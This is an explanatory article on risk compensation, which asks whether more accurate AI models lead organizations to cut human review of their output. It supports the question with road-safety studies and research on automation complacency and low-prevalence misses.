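# Risk compensation when better AI models reduce organizational vigilance

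## What risk compensation means for organizations that use AI

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which offsets part or all of the gain. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. Hedlund (2000) described this as people "using up" their additional safety through riskier actions. Economists also call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1975 that mandatory safety equipment had not lowered the death rate on American highways.

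The same thing can happen in an organization that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model. An insurer may use a model to assess claims, a hospital to mark suspicious areas on scans, and a software firm to write code, with people checking some of the output before it takes effect. When a new version of the model makes fewer errors, those people may check less carefully, and their managers may cut the review staff or give the model riskier work. The model then produces fewer errors, but a larger share of them gets past review.

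### Safeguards inside and outside the model

A model-level safeguard is a change to the AI system, such as better training, that makes errors or harmful actions rarer. Organizational safeguards lie outside the model and include staffing, review, monitoring, employee training, incident reporting and the authority to stop the system. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count both kinds as parts of one system, along with procurement practices, incentives and workplace culture. They argue that high benchmark scores and robustness are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety on their own, because accidents can happen when parts that each work as specified interact. Risk compensation is one such interaction. Even if the model performs as its developer promised and reviewers respond sensibly to what they see, harm to customers can fall by less than expected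 from the model's test results.

Vigilance is the effort that people and organizations put into noticing and correcting a system's errors. The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that reviewers find and correct. An escaped error is one that passes every check and takes effect. The catch rate usually rises and falls with vigilance, but it can fall while vigilance stays the same. If a new model no longer makes obvious mistakes but still makes subtle ones, reviewers who work as hard as before will find a smaller share of its errors.

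### A worked example

Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a month with a model that errs in 4% of them. Reviewers catch 75% of the 400 errors, so 100 escape. The office then adopts a new model that errs in 1% of cases, or 100 a month. If reviewers still catch 75%, 25 errors escape, which is 75 fewer than before. If the catch rate falls to 40%, 60 escape, so the reduction is only 40 instead of the expected 75. If nobody checks anything, all 100 errors escape, the same number as with the old model.

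The offset is the share of the expected safety gain that changed behavior cancels:

offset = (expected reduction in harm − actual reduction in harm) ÷ expected reduction in harm

The expected reduction is the reduction that would occur if everyone behaved as before. At a catch rate of 40%, the offset is (75 − 40) ÷ 75, or 47%.

| Situation | Model errors per month | Escaped errors | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
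| Old model, catch rate 75% | 400 | 100 | (baseline) |
| New model, catch rate 90% | 100 | 10 | −20% |
| New model, catch rate 75% | 100 | 25 | 0% |
| New model, catch rate 40% | 100 | 60 | 47% |
| New model, no checking | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| New model, no checking, 15,000 cases | 150 | 150 | 167% |

The formula comes from road safety. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote it as ΔS<sub>act</sub> = (1 + f) × ΔS<sub>eng</sub>. ΔS<sub>eng</sub> is the fraction by which engineers expect harm to fall if road users do not react, ΔS<sub>act</sub> is the fraction by which it does fall, and f measures the reaction. In the office at a 40% catch rate, ΔS<sub>eng</sub> is 75% and ΔS<sub>act</sub> is 40%, so f is −0.47. The offset is f with its sign reversed. Evans allowed for the whole range of outcomes. If f is below −1, the outcome is perverse, and the safety measure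 leaves people worse off. If f is above zero, the measure makes people more careful, as in the table's 90% row.

How much the office can relax its review depends on how much the model improved. Under the old arrangement, the model erred in 4% of cases and review missed a quarter of those errors, so errors escaped in 1% of cases. The new model's error rate happens to be 1% as well, so the office can drop review altogether and do no worse on the same 10,000 cases. If the new model erred in 2% of cases instead, reviewers would have to catch 50% of its errors just to hold escaped errors at 100. If they caught 40%, 120 errors would escape, and the better model would have led to more harm than the worse one.

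With the 1% model, only more or riskier cases can push the offset above 100%, as in the last row of the table. But someone presumably handled that row's extra 5,000 cases before the model did, so the comparison should also include any errors they made.

Kroll and colleagues criticize estimating risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components and then ignoring the small result. The office would make this mistake if it multiplied the new 1% error rate by the old 25% miss rate and planned for 25 missed errors. That calculation is valid only if the miss rate stays the same when the error rate drops.

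### Neighboring terms

Evans preferred the phrase "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation", which he thought implied that researchers knew the mechanism when they had only observed a change in outcomes. His objection applies to organizations too. A manager who doesn't fill a vacancy on the review team may be thinking about the budget, not risk. The phrase "risk compensation" works best as a name for the result, whatever the cause.

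*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes behavioral adaptation as the broadest of several ideas related to risk compensation, since it covers every change in behavior that a safety measure triggers, good or bad. Risk homeostasis, proposed by the psychologist Gerald Wilde, is the much stronger claim that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches it. If Wilde is right, riskier behavior cancels virtually all of a safety measure's benefit in the long run unless the target itself changes. Peltzman's theory doesn't specify how much of the benefit is lost. One can therefore accept that risk compensation occurs but reject homeostasis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* also distinguishes the two, treating compensation as behaviors that raise or lower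 the objective probability of harm and homeostasis as a hypothesis about the mind.

Moral hazard, a term from insurance, means that people take less care when somebody else bears the loss and cannot observe how careful they are. An office is in much the same position as an insured driver if its customers cannot see how it reviews its work but bear the losses from the errors it misses.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. A complacent reviewer approves a file without opening it because the last few hundred were fine. Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when the recommendation is wrong. A reviewer with this bias opens the file and reads the model's recommendation, but never looks for the bank statement that would contradict it.

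In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes two kinds of error that the literature attributes to automation bias. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission when they act on bad advice. Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) noted in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that researchers had typically studied the two separately, and they proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both.

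Complacency and bias are part of risk compensation only when a better model causes or worsens them. A reviewer can place too much trust in a poor model from the first day, without any improvement in safety. Both terms also describe only the person doing the checking, whereas risk compensation can involve the manager who decides how many reviewers to employ.

### Five routes from a better model to less safety

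A better model can lower vigilance or raise exposure to harm by five routes: attention, incentives, budgets, drift and wider use.

Lapses in attention are the most familiar reason reviewers become less careful. In the example, errors appeared in one case out of 25 with the old model and appear in one out of 100 with the new one. Long runs of correct output make it harder to keep looking closely, even for a reviewer who intends to. Incentives can also make a reviewer less careful, even one who is perfectly alert. Careful reading that used to turn up 300 errors a month now turns up 75, so the same effort accomplishes less, and a reviewer who skims is less likely to face consequences.

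Vigilance can fall through a budget decision, when managers compare the cost of the review team with the number of errors it finds and cut review hours. It can also drift downward without anyone deciding to reduce it. A reviewer skips the second signature on a busy afternoon, nothing goes wrong, and after some months nobody remembers that the procedure called for one. Kroll and colleagues count the discipline of following procedures that seem unnecessary as a form of maintenance, and say that organizations tend to undervalue it.

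Wider use differs from the other four because checking need not change. The office gives the model more cases, or moves it from routine renewals to contested claims, where a single error does more damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on insuring the most advanced AI systems, uses legal scholars' distinction between a policyholder's level of care (how cautiously someone drives, per mile) and level of activity (how much they drive). Less checking lowers care per case, while wider use raises activity, which can increase total harm even as the rate of escaped errors per case falls.

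### When less checking is the right response

Checking takes money and skilled people's time, and the hours a reviewer spends rereading correct output could go to other work. Vrolix, following the economists Crandall and Graham, writes that offsetting behavior by drivers "is not irrational". When safety becomes easier to achieve, people trade some of it for other things they want, and they may well still end up safer than before.

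Suppose that review costs the office $5 a case, or $50,000 a month, and that each escaped error does $300 of damage. With the old model, review prevented 300 errors a month and $90,000 of damage, so it was worth its cost. With the new model, the same $50,000 of review prevents only 75 errors and $22,500 of damage. Stopping review would produce an offset of 100%, but the office would have no more escaped errors than before the upgrade and would have $50,000 a month to spend elsewhere. Now suppose that each escaped error does $3,000 of damage, perhaps because it wrongly cuts off somebody's disability benefit. The offset from stopping review would still be 100%, but stopping would be a bad decision because it would save $50,000 a month and let through $225,000 of damage.

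Whether a fall in vigilance is a problem depends on its effect on total harm, including losses to people outside the organization, with each loss weighted by its seriousness. Counting the errors that get past review can mislead, since 25 wrongful denials of treatment may outweigh 100 misspelled addresses. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency generally require monitoring that falls below some normative rate and leads to failures in performance. A better model may lower the appropriate rate, so a reviewer who checks less than last year could still be checking enough.

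Two safeguards are substitutes when more of one lowers the value of adding the other. At the prices above, the better model cut the value of an unchanged review team by three quarters. Safeguards are complements when more of one raises that value. If the new model also flagged the cases in which it was least certain, for instance, an hour of review might find more errors than before, and cutting the review team because of the upgrade would be a mistake.

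### What would count as evidence

To show risk compensation, an investigator needs a model improvement, a later fall in checking (or a move to riskier use), and a comparison that indicates what would have happened without the improvement. The comparison is the hard part because checking can fall for other reasons. For example, an office that upgrades its model may cut review hours in the same quarter as part of general cutbacks.

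Reviews of safety research describe which study designs can show the effect of a change. *Effectiveness of road safety interventions* defines an impact evaluation as one that compares what happened to a group with what would have happened to it without the change. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* accepts randomized trials, before-and-after comparisons with a control group, and interrupted time series, which track a measure at several points before and after a change. It also accepts before-and-after studies of a single group but warns that they are open to serious error. For an AI upgrade, a good design might give some teams the new model several months before others and track how long reviewers in each team spend on a case.

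A single survey cannot show that better models have reduced vigilance. If it finds little checking in offices with good models, those offices may never have checked more. *Sexual risk behaviour among people living with HIV* had the same limit. It used a one-time survey, so it could not assess risk compensation, which would have required knowing how people behaved before treatment. Evidence that reviewers miss errors or say they trust the model is not enough either, because both could be true even if vigilance has not changed in years.

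Blinding an experiment can hide risk compensation, because people respond to the risk they perceive. Participants in a blinded placebo-controlled trial don't know whether they are taking the real drug. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, concludes that the standard comparisons in such a trial cannot measure risk compensation. An experiment that conceals from reviewers which model they are checking has a milder version of this problem. It could detect their response to a long run of correct answers, but not their response to the announcement of a better model or any changes their managers make to staffing.

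An office's records can also mislead it, because they include only the errors it catches. Suppose that reviewers used to correct 300 errors a month and now correct 40. The model could now be making errors in 1% of cases, with reviewers catching 40% of them and missing 60 errors a month. The count would fit equally well if the model made errors in about 0.5% of cases and reviewers still caught 75% of them, missing 13. To tell which is happening, the office has to recheck a random sample of finished cases, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. Even then, a lower catch rate might mean only that the remaining errors are harder to spot, so the office also needs a direct measure of effort, such as time spent per case or the share of files that reviewers open.

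## How much of past safety gains was lost to riskier behavior

Road safety researchers have spent about half a century measuring how much of a safety gain drivers cancel by taking more risks. Their estimates range from zero to more than 100%, partly because safety measures differ and partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists belts for every seat, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windshield that is harder to break through, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without such equipment. Peltzman checked this against accident data for 1947 to 1972. According to Vrolix, Peltzman fitted a statistical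 model to the years before regulation, using alcohol, youth, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend to account for deaths, then compared the model's predictions for the years after regulation with the actual deaths.

Peltzman found no reduction in the highway death rate, which amounts to an offset of about 100%. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying that the result he was most confident in was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He also found that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents causing property damage had increased.

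Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which includes speed, thrills and recklessness. Equipment that makes a crash easier to survive makes intensity less dangerous for drivers, so they choose more of it. Pedestrians face the faster cars but get no protection from a padded dashboard. Peltzman was less sure of this mechanism than of the death rate. In the abstract of *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", though he also concluded that regulation had prompted drivers to respond in offsetting ways. Riskier driving accounts for only part of his total, which also allowed for safety that car buyers would have demanded without any law.

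By 1984, many researchers believed that federal car safety standards had failed to save lives, and inferred that safer cars induced more dangerous driving, according to *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984). But the method behind this conclusion was fragile, because anything that raised deaths in the late 1960s and that the model handled badly could hide a real benefit of the standards. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted Peltzman's reliance on trends in published fatality data with research showing that seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupants' deaths in crashes.

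Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, examined 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, controlling for vehicle type and age. He estimated that the safety standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths over those four years. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Statistical controls can't remove every difference between drivers of old and new cars, so the study isn't conclusive, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that riskier driving cancelled the entire safety gain.

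Re-estimates of Peltzman's model also produced smaller offsets. Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. Vrolix reports that they found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) used a richer data set and found little or no offset. But Garbacz later found offsets in three studies of seat belts in New Zealand and the United States. These results vary too much with the data and the measure to be a good basis for any single percentage.

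### Seat belts

Estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths depend heavily on the method. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, collected examples of three kinds:

| Evidence | Estimated reduction in deaths |
|---|---|
| Crash tests | 25–69% |
| Records of people who crashed, with and without belts | 42–64% |
| State belt laws that took effect at different times | 4–9% |

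The last row includes Cohen and Einav (2003), who used the different years in which American states passed belt laws to estimate the reduction at 4–6%. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2024) added 22 years of data and estimated 5–9%.

The studies in the first and last rows measure different things, so the difference between their figures is not the offset. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge this, though they attribute the high figures partly to methods that ignore drivers' reactions. A belt law changes the habits of only some drivers. Suppose that a law raises belt use from 50% to 70%, and that a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%. If nobody drives differently, occupants' deaths should fall by about 12%. An actual fall of 6% would then mean an offset of about half, but comparing it with the 45% figure would suggest 87%. Selection also affects the comparison, because cautious people are more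 likely to buckle up and less likely to crash. Cohen and Einav found no significant support for the idea that belts encourage careless driving.

Deaths outside the car are better evidence of compensation, since belts can't protect people there. Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983. Harvey and Durbin (1986), whose work Vrolix summarizes, estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. Evans and Graham (1991) pooled data from all 50 American states for 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws cut car occupants' deaths by roughly 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%. These increases apply to smaller groups than car occupants, so they don't show that the laws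 caused more deaths than they prevented, but they do suggest that compensation harmed people who had no part in it.

### Brakes, airbags and racing cars

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer during hard braking. After ABS had done well in tests, Aschenbrenner and Biehl ran a trial with taxi drivers in Munich. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behavior in 1985 and 1986.

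Vrolix reports that the taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept less accurately to their lanes and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of records, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

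Because assignment was random, the difference cannot be due to reckless drivers choosing cars with ABS. However, crashes in a single fleet are too rare to distinguish an offset of 100% from a somewhat smaller one. The changes in driving are more convincing, and a study in Oslo supports them. Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed taxis on the airport route and found that those with ABS followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without.

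Larger crash studies also found little net benefit from early ABS, but riskier driving was only part of the reason. Evans and Gerrish (1996) estimated that on wet roads ABS made a car 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be struck from behind. The increase is probably because a car with better brakes can stop faster than the car behind it. Anyone comparing total accidents before and after a safety measure would count such collisions as risk compensation, even if nobody drove differently.

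The evidence on airbags is weaker. Hoffer and Millner (1992) found that injury claims rose relative to other cars for 16 of 21 models that gained a driver's airbag as standard equipment. Peterson and colleagues (1995) added more models and years, and found the effect in two of the four yearly comparisons. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used data on individual drivers and concluded that riskier driving appeared to offset the technical benefits of early airbags and ABS. However, Maheshri and Winston now doubt that records of individual crashes can establish cause and effect.

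Risk-taking is unusually easy to study in stock-car racing because cars, drivers and crashes are all on record. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) both found support for the Peltzman effect in NASCAR, the main American series. Racing drivers can win prizes by taking risks, and fear of a crash may be their main restraint. A commuter stuck in traffic has much less opportunity to take extra risks in a safer car, so the racing results probably overstate the effect on ordinary roads.

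### The case against full compensation

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis holds that people adjust their behavior to keep risk at a target level, so in the long run riskier behavior would normally offset near 100% of a safety gain. Supporters often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply at first, then returned to their earlier levels within about a year as drivers got used to the change. This shows that people take more care when a road feels dangerous, but not that they return to a fixed target level of risk after every safety improvement.

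Lasting safety gains are a problem for the theory of risk homeostasis. Evans and Graham rejected it because the fall in occupants' deaths after seat belt laws matched engineers' predictions. A review by Elvik (2004) found that lighting a previously dark road reduced fatal accidents in darkness by 64% on average, although 19% of the individual estimates showed more accidents. Maheshri and Winston note that the American road fatality rate fell by about 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. Because the theory gives no way to measure people's target level of risk, a defender could answer almost any evidence by saying that the target had changed, in this case that Americans' target fell throughout those 90 years.

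Wilde thought that safety could improve if people had a reason to want less risk. His article in the ILO Encyclopaedia describes two American mines that rewarded workers for safety. Days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of their earlier level at one mine and 2% at the other, and the schemes showed no sign of weakening over more than a decade. Bonuses can discourage workers from reporting accidents, so these figures may overstate the improvement. Even if motives matter, it doesn't follow that better equipment is useless.

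The evidence fits partial compensation better than none or full compensation, and the amount varies widely between safety measures. Results can differ even for a single measure. According to *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023), one study found that helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, while another found that men rode faster with one and women did not.

### Hedlund's conditions and a better AI model

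Hedlund proposed four conditions that help predict when people will compensate for a safety measure. They must notice the measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behavior, and be free to do so. All four can apply to an organization that receives a better AI model.

Drivers notice better brakes every time they use them. An office usually knows when it has a new model, because the developer announces it and publishes test scores, and reviewers find fewer mistakes. If a supplier improves the model without telling anyone, managers have no announcement to react to, though reviewers may still notice the change in their daily work.

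The second condition is whether the measure changes the user's task, attitude or sense of risk. A model that makes fewer everyday mistakes changes all three for a reviewer. If the new version only handles a type of fraud that appears twice a year better, most reviewers will see no difference and have little reason to check less.

The motive to take more risk is usually strong. A driver who goes faster arrives sooner, and an office that checks its work less saves wages and finishes cases earlier. The motive is weaker for a doctor or engineer who signs each decision and could lose a professional license over a bad one.

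How freely people can change their behavior depends on their role. Vrolix points out that drivers have a lot of freedom because the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously. A reviewer may have less, since software can prevent them from closing a case until they have opened the evidence. But the software does not make them read the evidence, and it does not constrain the manager who decides how many reviewers to employ. The manager can change the review policy at will unless a law or contract sets a minimum.

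An ordinary office with a better model therefore meets all four conditions. Hedlund stated them as rules of thumb for when people will not compensate, so meeting them makes compensation plausible but doesn't indicate how large it will be. Elvik, whose hypotheses Vrolix also describes, hypothesized that larger technical improvements produce more adaptation, and that measures that prevent accidents produce more than measures that limit injuries. A model with a lower error rate prevents errors, much as better brakes prevent accidents, while the ability to reverse a wrong payment limits the harm, as an airbag does. If the evidence from driving carries over, organizations will relax more in response to the better model than to the ability to undo its mistakes.

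### Where organizations differ from drivers

Drivers with brakes and seat belts still control the car themselves, whereas someone reviewing an AI model's work supervises a machine, as people do in partially automated cars. Organizations also differ from drivers in what they know, how they adjust and who gets hurt.

Most drivers never experience a fatal crash, so they have to judge the danger by feel. An organization can read error statistics, which could help it match its checking to the new model. But statistics can also make it overreact sooner, because the model's lower error rate is available on the day of the upgrade, while a fall in the share of errors its checks catch goes unnoticed until somebody measures it.

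An organization adjusts to new risks more slowly than a driver, who can slow down within seconds of seeing ice. It adjusts through its budget, and if it has dismissed half its reviewers, it may need months to hire and train replacements. How much review it cuts, and so whether the cuts offset some or all of the safety gain, depends on how it weighs the cost of review against the losses it expects to bear.

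Drivers may lose only a small share of safety gains to riskier behavior because they also endanger themselves, which gives them a reason to limit the risks they take. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim can leave most of the harm with the customer, who may never learn that a model made the decision. Lawsuits, regulators and lost business shift some of the cost back to the insurer. Where these pressures are weak, riskier behavior could well offset more of the safety gains than studies of ordinary drivers suggest.

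## Why people watch a reliable machine less closely

Someone reviewing a good AI model's work rarely finds a mistake. According to psychologists, when a machine works correctly many times in a row, the person watching it comes to expect that it will keep working, and then looks at it less often or without taking much in. Nothing bad happens while the machine works, which strengthens the habit, so when the machine fails, the failure may go unnoticed. Parasuraman and Manzey describe this as a loop in which trouble-free experience makes people more complacent, while noticing a failure makes them more careful again.

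### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that companies automate industrial plants because automatic control does the job better than a person, yet they ask a human operator to check that it is working. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but somebody must notice when the alarms fail. The operator probably won't, because people do not monitor equipment well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

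Some of the difficulty would remain even if operators paid perfect attention. A computer may decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can't retrace its decisions in time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. That judgment is a poor test if the company uses the computer because people aren't good enough at the task. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, might require the greatest investment in training.

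Her half-hour limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens. A reviewer of insurance claims reads a different story in every file and may stay alert for longer. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her concerns with case studies from three fields and concluded that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Constant and varying reliability

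In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults did three tasks on a simulated flight display. They used a joystick to keep a target centered, moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and monitored four meters for malfunctions. Software automated the third task by detecting and correcting malfunctions, but it missed some, and participants had ten seconds to spot each of those. The researchers told them to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also to supervise the software, which was described to them as not completely reliable.

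Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In the constant-reliability condition, the software detected 14 malfunctions in every block for some participants and nine in every block for others. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. On average, the software missed the same number of malfunctions in both conditions. After the fourth block, participants in the variable condition were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed. Those in the constant condition did substantially worse, with the gap emerging after about 20 minutes. The researchers attributed this gap to people forming an opinion of unchanging automation early and then not reconsidering it.

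Within the constant condition, however, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven. If people caught the same share of those missed malfunctions at both levels, none of the better software's advantage was offset. This is a weak test of risk compensation, because 24 people split four ways are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Even the better software missed one malfunction in eight, a high failure rate for a machine people are supposed to trust. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even with automation that was 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this.

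### Other tasks, expertise and training

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the meters was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed other research and likewise found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A claims reviewer who also answers customers' calls is therefore at more risk of complacency than one who only reviews claims.

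According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that results for drivers of partially automated cars are mixed, though some studies show a marked increase in glances away from the road.

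People seem to check a machine more closely if their training included failures of the machine. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage faults in a simulated plant with an automated aid, and recorded how much information they looked up to verify its advice. People who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked it more thoroughly afterward, although some complacency remained. Not everyone who checked too little followed wrong advice.

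### When the machine does more of the task

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to examine what happens as a machine takes over more of a task. The degree of automation is low when software marks suspicious claims, higher when it recommends a decision, and higher still when it pays the claim unless somebody objects.

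As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine operation and had less work to do, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the machine went from helping people interpret information to choosing an action for them.

The degree of automation is different from reliability. An office can install a more accurate model without giving it any new decisions to make, and the meta-analysis doesn't show how that would affect vigilance. Researchers also disagree about how well the findings apply outside the laboratory. Johnson (2025) treats them as a clear trade-off, whereas Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think the behavior of complex systems is essentially unpredictable.

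### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if no machine is involved. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects, as if they were screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

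One reason is that people end a search sooner when they rarely find anything. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) also found that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, though their ability to tell a target from a distractor stays about the same. Some misses may be slips made while answering "no" repeatedly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed few rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) offered the same option in a harder search, people still often missed some kinds of rare target.

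This differs from misplaced trust, because Wolfe's participants had no machine to trust. A reviewer could distrust a new AI model, open every file and still catch a smaller share of its errors because errors are rarer. Telling that reviewer to be more skeptical might not help.

Even if reviewers' miss rate nearly doubles, most of the safety gain from a better model can remain. Suppose that a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% over 10,000 cases, and that reviewers miss errors at the same rates as Wolfe's searchers. With the old model they would miss 16% of 1,000 errors, or 160. With the new one they would miss 30% of 100, or 30. Had the miss rate stayed at 16%, they would have missed only 16, so reduced vigilance cancels 14 of the 144 fewer missed errors, or about 10% of the gain. Reading a claim is not much like searching an image for a hammer, so the real figure could be quite different.

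### Generative AI and accountability

Generative AI adds a further difficulty because its mistakes often appear in fluent, plausible text. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), ran six experiments with 1,370 participants to study why employees fail to check such text. They define AI complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output, which makes it closer to a choice than a lapse of attention. In each experiment, participants played the role of an employee and received AI output with at least one factual error.

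| Task | Error in the AI output | What else the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for a clothing shop | Shop open around the clock; free shipping on every order | Nothing |
| Summary of customer feedback | Praise for color options that no customer had mentioned | Nothing |
| Email for a car dealer | Online-only offer described as valid in the showroom too | Nothing |
| Refund request | Missing charger left out | Complexity and workload |
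| Clinic schedule | Doctor's break left out | Working alone or in a team |
| Warranty letter | Fault blamed on the customer's power supply | Judged by procedure or by outcome |

In the clothing shop experiment, the researchers told some participants to check everything thoroughly, send it to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts. Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, both here and in the other five experiments. Each extra point on the complacency score was associated with 75% higher odds of accepting the wrong opening hours. The score was not significantly associated with accepting the two correct posts, so complacent participants weren't just approving everything more often.

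The evidence that accountability prevents errors is less direct. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but their main analyses used how accountable people said they felt. A conscientious person may feel more accountable and also check more, whatever the instructions. In the first three experiments, feeling less accountable had no significant direct effect on accepting wrong output once the analysis controlled for complacency, so the case for accountability depends on an indirect link through complacency.

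Complacency also differs from overreliance, Le and Kunz's term for believing that the AI knows best. In the car dealer experiment, people who felt less accountable were more complacent but did not rely on the AI's expertise significantly more. The indirect effect on accepting the wrong email was statistically significant through complacency but not through overreliance, although the difference between the two effects fell just short of significance.

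Working conditions mattered too. In the refund experiment, low accountability was clearly associated with complacency only when the procedure was complicated and other urgent jobs were waiting, which fits the earlier finding about competing tasks. In the clinic experiment, complacent people were less willing to oversee the AI's output only if they worked in a team. In the warranty experiment, complacency was associated with a greater tendency to trust incorrect output when the company judged employees on following procedure, but not when it judged them on results. Among the 160 retail workers who assessed the customer feedback summary, those with longer careers were not significantly less complacent.

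None of these experiments varied how often the AI made mistakes, and participants saw too few of its outputs to build trust through a long run of success. The experiments therefore can't show that a better model lowers vigilance. They do suggest that people may skip checks because nobody will ask about them, even if they don't think the AI is especially good. How an employer pays for careful review could also affect whether people check.

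### Looking less often as rational sampling

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent. People with several things to watch must divide their attention, and they should look less often at a source that rarely goes wrong. Suppose a reviewer handles equal numbers of files from two models, one with errors in 4% of its files and the other in 1%. If the errors are equally harmful and equally easy to find, the reviewer will find four times as many per hour in the worse model's files. The reviewer should give those files priority, even though this means missing some of the better model's errors.

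Even people who check the meters at sensible intervals will miss some failures. In the flight simulation, an uncorrected malfunction lasted ten seconds. A person who glanced at the meters every 20 seconds would catch about half of them, and looking more often would take time from the joystick and the fuel tanks. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers should compare how often people look with how often they ought to, and call them complacent only if they look less often than they should. The 1992 study measured how many malfunctions people caught but not how often they looked at the meters, and its instructions gave them a good reason to look elsewhere.

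The results of that experiment do not fit the objection perfectly. If people had been matching their glances to the failure rate, those whose software missed seven malfunctions per block should have watched more closely than those whose software missed two, and probably caught a larger share, but their share was not significantly larger. People whose software varied in reliability caught far more malfunctions than people whose software had constant reliability, yet did no worse on the joystick and fuel tasks. The constant group could apparently have watched the meters more closely without harming its other work, though this might have been more tiring. Some of the difference may still have been rational, because someone who has seen the software get worse has reason to expect it to get worse again.

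Bahner and colleagues came closer to the comparison that Moray and Inagaki wanted by measuring whether people looked up enough information to verify the aid's advice, and they found that many did not. But full verification is a demanding standard, and it may not be worth the effort when mistakes are rare and easy to fix.

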